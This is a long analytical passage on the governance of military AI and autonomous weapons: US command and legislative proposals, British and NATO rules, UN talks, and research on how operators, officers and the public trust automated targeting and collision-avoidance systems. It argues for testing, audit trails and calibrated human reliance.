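The portfolio manager buys and certifies systems. A new command would organise the forces that use them, and might buy systems too. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 and said it would have "service-like authorities" and combine procurement with operations. The closest existing model is US Special Operations Command, which trains its own forces and buys some of its own equipment.

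The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, so it has no authority over requirements. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team plans to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October 2027. The team's leaders say that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

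Putting buyers and users under one command should shorten the continuous cycle that the Defense Science Board wanted, because operators who found that the classifier failed in blowing dust would work for the same commander as the people paying to retrain it. But this arrangement could also make the user representative's agreement to serious and high risks a weaker safety check, because the user and the buyer would report to the same four-star officer. The law or charter that creates the command could fix this by letting the user representative appeal to someone outside the command.

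The published founding texts differ in how much they cover.

| Discipline | NSPM-11 | Portfolio manager's memorandum | The command's approved mission, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Reliability, robustness and control | Power to set certification standards | Not named |
| Information assurance | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Mentioned only under supply chains, which other officials lead | Not named |
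| Anti-tamper | Not named, though agencies must help companies stop rivals copying their models | Not named | Not named |
| Audit trail | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The anti-tamper directive still applies to the portfolio manager's programmes despite the omission, and a mission statement is too short to list engineering disciplines. But new organisations tend to measure what is in their founding documents. The manager has to brief the Deputy Secretary every quarter on production milestones and test results, and nobody has asked how many systems have engagements that an outsider could reconstruct.

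### Proposals in Congress

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create the clearest duty to keep an audit trail. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the bill the day before the president signed NSPM-11. It would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for review after an engagement. The bill covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so the duty would apply to the example aircraft's current version and probably to the unarmed scout.

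Other parts of the bill are stricter but cover fewer systems. Before the Pentagon fielded a weapon able to select and engage targets without human supervision, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify it. The review would include an independent red team using jamming, spoofing and other manipulation, and the weapon would have to be retested after any significant software update. The aircraft's second version would need this certificate. The bill does not define "significant", so a programme that retrains its classifier three times a year could argue that none of the updates was significant. The bill also does not mention anti-tamper.

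The bill's design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A drafter might want that qualifier for the duty to include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a system is jammed, because manual control of an uncrewed aircraft usually depends on the link that the jammer has cut. For the example aircraft, a realistic fail-safe is to lock the weapon and fly home.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require records of target selection data and logic, write the existing review process into law and create a repository for failures and near misses. It would also give new duties to the Pentagon's test office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

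Kelly's version of the repository would include cases in which a system picked a target against its commander's intent but never fired. These records could be very valuable because near misses are far more common than disasters. If a classifier labelled ten ambulances as trucks and operators rejected all ten, the repository would contain ten warnings before anyone died. The bill is modelled on aviation safety reporting and would let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal.

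Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House Armed Services Committee bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. This would close a gap, because software that recommends targets can contribute to a wrongful strike without being a weapon.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed. One section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concerns the availability of the test office's annual reports, which the office had removed from its website. Committee provisions often change or disappear during negotiations, and even an agreed text is not binding until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

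### The dispute over speed and responsibility

Officials have a serious argument that delay leads to deaths. In the June memorandum, Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year while the United States has been slow to field its own. The argument is strongest for counter-drone defences, because troops without them are exposed every day. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force.

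This corrects a genuine bias, because a hazard log lists the people a weapon might kill but not those who die waiting for it. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the threat. Ignoring other costs, a delay for testing saves lives if

q × D > L × m

where q is the chance that the tests find and fix a fatal fault, D is the number of deaths the fault would have caused, L is the number of lives the system would save each month and m is the length of the delay in months. Suppose q is 5 per cent and D is 10, so that testing saves half a life on average. A three-month delay costs 0.3 lives at a base where the system would save one person every ten months, and testing is worth it. At the front, where the system would save two people a month, the delay costs six lives and the force should field it now.

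Recording only the right-hand side would create the opposite bias. An officer who delays a request appears in a report to the task force, but one who approves a faulty system is not recorded unless something goes wrong. A fair record would also count the faults that testing caught. D can also grow, because an adversary who discovers a fault can trigger it repeatedly.

The counter-drone case also has fairly little bearing on offensive weapons. Directive 3000.09 exempts many defensive systems from senior review. Officials can't use the urgency of shooting down drones to justify quickly approving an aircraft that hunts radars for 30 minutes without a communications link.

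Officials' second argument is that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", as a defence official told NOTUS. According to the introduction to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz, NSPM-11 likewise puts accountability in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. This argument has considerable merit because commanders know the mission and are already subject to military law, while software cannot be disciplined.

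The same official said that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which goes further than the directive. The 2023 text requires appropriate levels of human judgement, but it allows autonomous weapons once senior officials have approved them. Holding a commander responsible is fair only if an inquiry can establish what the commander knew. For the strike on the bus, an inquiry would need to establish what picture, label and warnings were on the screen. Officials who rely on command responsibility therefore have more reason than most people to want a mandatory audit trail.

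Critics focus on what happens when a system rushed into service fails. Senator Gallego asked Hegseth how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases caused by software that only recommends targets. He also asked whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. His letter describes risks but cites no incident, so the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are better evidence for his point. They also support the officials in one respect, because people were formally responsible for those engagements, but that responsibility did not prevent the deaths of aircrew.

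Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is less worried about a new directive. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would also like Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that work, but they need tests to identify those weapons, and a buyer with a deadline may prefer to avoid testing.

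Both sides can use the war in Iran as an example. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could process before the AI-supported Maven system, according to a Just Security article on civilian protection. That averages one target every 86 seconds, which would allow very little scrutiny if one team reviewed them all, but 50 teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each. A record of review times would show how much attention each target received, which the total does not.

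In the same period, a US strike hit a school in Minab. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are right, the case is weak evidence against AI but stronger evidence against relying on commanders' responsibility alone. The Pentagon had not announced that its investigation was complete when the Just Security article appeared.

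The critics' other main objection is to vague terms. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement" has no agreed definition, and the United States told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. That reply is reasonable for the general principle, since a crew defending a ship has seconds to act, while an operator watching a parked truck may have an hour.

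The reply works less well for terms that decide which rules apply. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the "specific target group" that the commander selected or has begun choosing targets itself. The example aircraft avoids this problem because a selection expires 20 seconds after the link is lost. A directive could require such a limit for every semi-autonomous weapon without setting the same number for all.

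Critics also object that the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Officials can fairly answer that forces at war may need a system before the reviews can be finished. Both concerns would be easier to meet if each waiver expired after, say, 180 days and the programme had to keep full logs in the meantime as evidence for the later review.

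The Pentagon lacks the power to close some gaps. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out in 2023 that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, including for policing and border control. NSPM-11 orders a common policy for AI in national security systems, which covers part of that gap but would not apply to an ordinary police force.

### The United Kingdom's JSP 936

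The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. A joint service publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook, and the first part of JSP 936 is mandatory. The publication covers AI across defence, so it would apply to the unarmed scout that Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

British project teams have to apply the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles throughout a system's life: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They assess the ethical risks and refer serious ones upwards. Each main defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how its teams follow the rules. The US Directive 3000.09 has no exact equivalent to this role and instead has a few very senior officials review a few weapons. The British officer is closer to everyday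 projects but works for the organisation whose projects they oversee.

Safety requirements are set separately. A British version of the example aircraft would have to satisfy the Military Aviation Authority's rules and would need a safety case, which is a written argument that the aircraft is safe enough for its intended use. The Authority is independent of the project team, which should make it harder for a project manager under time pressure to set the safety standard.

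JSP 936 requires teams to document their work, so a team should be able to show why it judged a classifier acceptable. It does not prescribe a common format for recording engagements, so each project still has to decide whether to keep, for example, the exact image that the classifier labelled "truck". A project with excellent development records could therefore still have a poor record of what happened in a strike.

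### NATO's principles of responsible use

NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the explainability and traceability principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The wording resembles that of the Pentagon's "traceable" principle and has the same weakness, because a programme could satisfy it without keeping an engagement log.

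NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 and gave it the job of developing a certification standard for responsible AI. But the alliance owns few systems and cannot force an ally to certify a national weapon. Its technical standards take effect when individual allies adopt them.

| Question | US Directive 3000.09 | UK JSP 936 | NATO principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI across defence | AI that NATO and its members use |
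| Who must show something? | The weapon's programme | The project team | NATO bodies and each ally |
| What must they show? | Safe design, realistic tests and legal review | Managed ethical risks and dependable performance | That their use follows the principles |
| To whom? | Senior officials, for most autonomous weapons | Responsible officers and, for aircraft, the aviation regulator | Mostly their own national authorities |
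| Is an engagement log mandatory? | Not explicitly | No common log prescribed | No |

NATO could probably do the most good on the last row. If a British sensor found a vehicle, a third ally's network passed on its position and an American aircraft attacked it, investigators would need three logs with synchronised clocks and the same identity for the vehicle in each to reconstruct the engagement. The Vincennes crew may have lost track of an airliner because two ships of the same navy had given it different numbers. Allies could share a log format without agreeing on ethics or revealing how their classifiers work. A force that wanted to join a combined operation would have a practical reason to adopt the format.

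### Traceability in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. Just Security attributes this partly to disagreement over definitions. The talks did produce 11 guiding principles in 2019, which relate to most of the four disciplines. Under these principles, states should assess and mitigate risks during design, testing and deployment. They should also consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon. Humans must remain responsible, within a chain of command.

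The principles require accountability but don't mention traceability or records. Some states have since proposed that autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A treaty that included this list would also need to specify which events a weapon must log and how long its owner must keep the log, because "traceable" could mean anything from an archive of training data to a signed record of every missile release.

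A US-led political declaration of 2023, negotiated outside the UN, is more specific about development. States that endorse it say their military AI should be developed with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. The declaration is not legally binding and gives outsiders no access. If the example aircraft struck a bus in another country, that country's investigators would still depend on what its owner chose to show them.

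## Whether these measures make people trust the systems

Like foreign investigators, most people with a say in whether the example aircraft flies must judge it by what its owner shows them. They will never read its hazard log, and only a few cleared specialists will know how its tamper sensors work. The four requirements could therefore make the aircraft more trustworthy without changing the opinion of anyone who hasn't seen these details.

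### Tate's objection to built-in trust

Tate (2021) argued in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* that designers and testers cannot build any important kind of trust into an autonomous system. He wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that researches security questions for the US government.

He argues that the word "trust" covers several different decisions. A commander needs enough justified confidence to authorise a system's use. An operator needs to rely on it for the right tasks, which also depends on training and displays. Congress needs reasons to pay for it, and the public needs to believe that it serves national security within ethical limits. Evidence that settles one decision may be useless for another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's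 president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That was irrelevant to regulators, but it may well have reassured passengers.

Tate also counts people's behaviour as part of trustworthiness. He defines a trustworthy system as one that does its job well, avoids doing undesirable things, and works with its human partners in a way that leads them to use it correctly. A machine can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Tate cites AI tools for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinics, the tools raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. People's reliance also changes with experience and outside events after the designers have finished. Designers therefore cannot build in trust on their own, and must use trial and error with users to find displays and working methods that produce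 the right reliance.

The best reply is that the requirements are meant to supply evidence on which different people can base their trust, not to create trust directly. Tate gives much of this reply himself when he recommends assurance cases that state what evidence each audience needs for each claim. The example aircraft, for instance, must never release a weapon more than 20 seconds after losing its link. To trust that it won't, the commander needs the trial results, and the operator needs a countdown on her screen when the link drops. A member of the public might need an independent official to confirm that the trials took place.

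Tate is right that good engineering does not automatically produce trust, but "no important kind" seems too strong if it means that design choices have little influence. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers behind the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS). They concluded that its design and testing promoted well-calibrated trust, and credited a close fit between the engineers' culture and the test pilots'. This is consistent with Tate's point about trial and error, because the engineers needed the pilots.

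### What each audience can see

The people who need grounds for trusting the example aircraft would probably see very different parts of the four measures.

| Audience | System safety | Information assurance | Anti-tamper | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Limits and warnings in flight | Link status and intrusion alerts | Nothing, except false alarms | Replays after a flight, if the unit offers them |
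| Commanders | Accepted risks and operating limits | The authorisation and its conditions | A statement of remaining risk, if cleared | Reports on particular engagements |
| Testers | The hazard log and trial results | Red-team results | The independent evaluation, if cleared | The full log |
| Lawmakers | Briefings and summaries | Findings from government auditors | A classified briefing, if they ask | A summary of an inquiry |
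| Allies | What the owner shares, plus their own trials if they buy the aircraft | Rules for connecting to their networks | A sealed unit they may not open | Entries the owner discloses |
| The public | Press reports of accidents | Occasional published audits | Evidence that a policy exists | Whatever an inquiry publishes |

An operator's direct experience of anti-tamper protection can only lower her trust, even if the protection is excellent. She never hears about it when an adversary in a distant laboratory fails to extract something, but when the protection malfunctions, she loses the software of a working aircraft. Allies that buy the aircraft may also notice that the seals keep out their own engineers.

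Testers see the most evidence, but everyone else learns of it through summaries. A lawmaker may have one paragraph covering thousands of trials, and has to judge the people who wrote it as much as the aircraft. Losing staff and public reports at the Pentagon's test office could therefore reduce trust in a weapon even if it had not changed.

### Pilots and the ground-collision system

Auto-GCAS gives the best field evidence because pilots risk their lives with it and can switch it off. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of air safety slides, pilots at first resisted it fiercely even though it could save their lives.

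Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for about 20 to 60 minutes each, after an online survey. The pilots' main concern was false alarms. Earlier designs had measured danger by height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS engineers measured it by time, and asked pilots where the limit should be:

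1. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold.
2. They rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.
3. Engineers worked out the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.
4. The time between the pilots' threshold and that last moment became the "nuisance budget", the period in which the system could take over without annoying anyone.

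The pilots also valued the system's reliability, which approached 98 per cent in preventing this kind of crash, and its recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training. Two arrows on the display move together as the aircraft nears a recovery, so pilots can anticipate what the system is about to do.

The boundary monitor on the example aircraft could meet the same resistance. To allow for a patient spoofer, the monitor has to start the aircraft's turn about 17 seconds earlier. This makes the aircraft safer, but an operator who keeps losing sight of vehicles near the edge may trust it less and press the engineers to loosen the limit.

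Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, with a healthy scepticism, and that reports of lives saved informed that trust. In a separate online survey of 142 fighter pilots, only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation, so most had to rely on such reports. The manufacturer's own account, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, now credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

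These studies mostly concern trust. The claim "trusted appropriately" rests on interviews with pilots, which cannot show whether they relied on the system to the right degree. Both teams worried that the arrows might encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground than before. Flight records from before and after installation could test this. The research also had close ties to its subject. The Air Force Research Laboratory funded the original case study, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, and several of the researchers worked for organisations involved in the system.

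Laboratory research supports the pilots' view of performance. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's performance and other attributes mattered more to trust than its surroundings did, though the average correlation between trust and the factors examined was a modest 0.26. Later reviews cited by Lyons and colleagues add low false-alarm rates, transparency, familiarity and human-like features. A friendly voice on the example aircraft might well raise trust without improving the classifier, so trust could become less well calibrated.

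### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has run the most relevant experiments on officers. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw many future generals and admirals. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from one to five. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including precision, autonomy, casualties and regulation.

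Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports effects on a zero-to-one scale, which are converted back to the five-point scale here. The highest level of civilian casualties reduced trust by about 1.2 points compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.4 points compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy reduced it by nearly 0.4 compared with mixed human and machine control, and international regulation raised it by nearly 0.4 compared with no regulation. Average trust was almost identical under US and international oversight, at 0.66 and 0.67 on the zero-to-one scale, so having some oversight may matter more than who provides it.

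These results offer some support for the requirements, since officers responded to the things that safety work and testing try to establish. But the scenarios told officers how precise the technology was and how many civilians it killed, whereas a commander deciding whether to send out the example aircraft has only evidence of uncertain quality. The experiment also could not measure calibration, because the technology was imaginary and no rating could be right or wrong. Lushenko presents the findings as about strategic decisions, but the officers read about Army forces using a technology in war, so the findings are more relevant to weapons than that framing suggests.

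A second experiment suggests that armed forces may use systems they do not trust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) divided war college officers into five groups. Four read about AI used for tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight, and the fifth read a neutral description. Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. They may have felt obliged to accept a way of fighting that their services had already chosen. If so, distrust will not necessarily keep a poor system out of service, and formal checks matter more.

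Younger people may also set a lower standard. Lushenko extended the first experiment to nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission.

### Whether people follow the right advice

To measure calibration, researchers have to give people advice that is sometimes wrong and see what they do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did this in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or under and had some university education.

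Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
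| Changed their answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two groups expressed almost the same trust in AI, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. A survey of trust alone would not have detected the difference that matters most in combat.

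The cadets' response to testing is the closest thing here to direct support for the requirements. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as "extensively tested" as for the other adviser, while the public responded to both in almost the same way. Evidence can therefore affect how much people rely on a system, at least among people who know what testing means. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets could not have known this, so they responded sensibly to the claim they were given, and they would presumably have responded the same way to a false claim from a contractor.

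Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain the cadets' better results, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, which is close to chance. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and AI background. However, the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the test three years before they did.

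Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice (229 rounds to 20 for the cadets). This looks like too little trust, though some people may have been confident in their first answer. The training that seems to protect cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice.

Over-reliance may be worse in service than in this experiment, where wrong advice was nearly as common as right advice. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the example aircraft's classifier is right 99 times in 100, its operator gets very little practice at catching its mistakes.

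Operators also have to judge several machines at once. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes research on the "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable part lowers trust in a whole system. Experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. This is encouraging for an operator with four aircraft, one of which has an outdated classifier, provided the display shows which one.

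### Explanations and displayed confidence

A display can raise acceptance without improving judgement. Suppose the classifier labels 100 vehicles, 90 correctly and 10 wrongly:

| Display | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| Label with a persuasive explanation | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 |
| Label with a useful warning | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 84 |

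The persuasive explanation produces the most trust and one more wrongful selection than the plain label. The useful warning produces less trust overall but helps the operator tell good labels from bad.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Displaying the AI's confidence has worked slightly better. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people adjust their trust case by case, while explanations of individual predictions did not. The scores still did not improve the final decisions, partly because people need information the machine lacks to correct its errors. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.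 Neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed that result.

Making people think before they rely on an AI seems to work better than only giving them explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs encouraged users to question the advice and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people engage with a problem before relying on the AI, for example by deciding before they saw its answer. This reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least.

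For the example aircraft, the ground station could hide the label "truck" until the operator has recorded what she sees. She might complain about the delay and report lower trust in a survey, even if fewer buses were hit. A programme that judged its displays by operator satisfaction would probably remove the feature. The experiments used civilian tasks with no enemy and little at stake, so the programme would need to test the delay in a realistic exercise before adopting it.

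### What reaches the public

The public judges the armed force as well as the machine. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study in which people separated trust in AI from trust in the organisations that use it. Participants accepted AI for logistics but not for lethal decisions, and relied on the media for much of what they believed. Older surveys found majorities against military AI, but support rose when the questions presented autonomous weapons as necessary or as under development in other countries, neither of which concerns how well the weapons work.

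Most surveys about military AI cover its uses rather than its safeguards. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The descriptions differ in whether force is involved and who decides, but none mentions testing, security or records. Answers to such questions can't show whether a defence ministry would change anyone's mind by publishing an audit summary.

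### Anti-tamper and audit trails

None of these experiments with pilots, officers or cadets varied anti-tamper protection or the presence of an audit trail, so they do not show whether either measure affects trust. The officers' preference for oversight suggests that audit trails might increase trust, because overseeing an engagement requires records. But an officer might value a regulator and still resent a recorder whose data could be used against her.

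Anti-tamper can probably improve an operator's trust only indirectly, by keeping the enemy from learning how to fool the classifier. Audit trails could improve it more directly, because after each flight a unit could replay the labels she accepted and show her which were wrong. This would give her feedback she otherwise doesn't get from a reliable classifier, whether or not she liked the recorder.

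A programme could test this in a simulator by giving replays to half its operators and ordinary debriefings to the rest. If replays cut the acceptance of wrong labels from 18 to 8 per cent, roughly the adjusted gap between the public and the West Point cadets, each group would need about 175 independent decisions on wrong labels for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. With one wrong label in 100, each group would have to judge about 17,500 labels. The programme could save time by making the simulated classifier err more often, but the operators would then become more suspicious than on a real flight.
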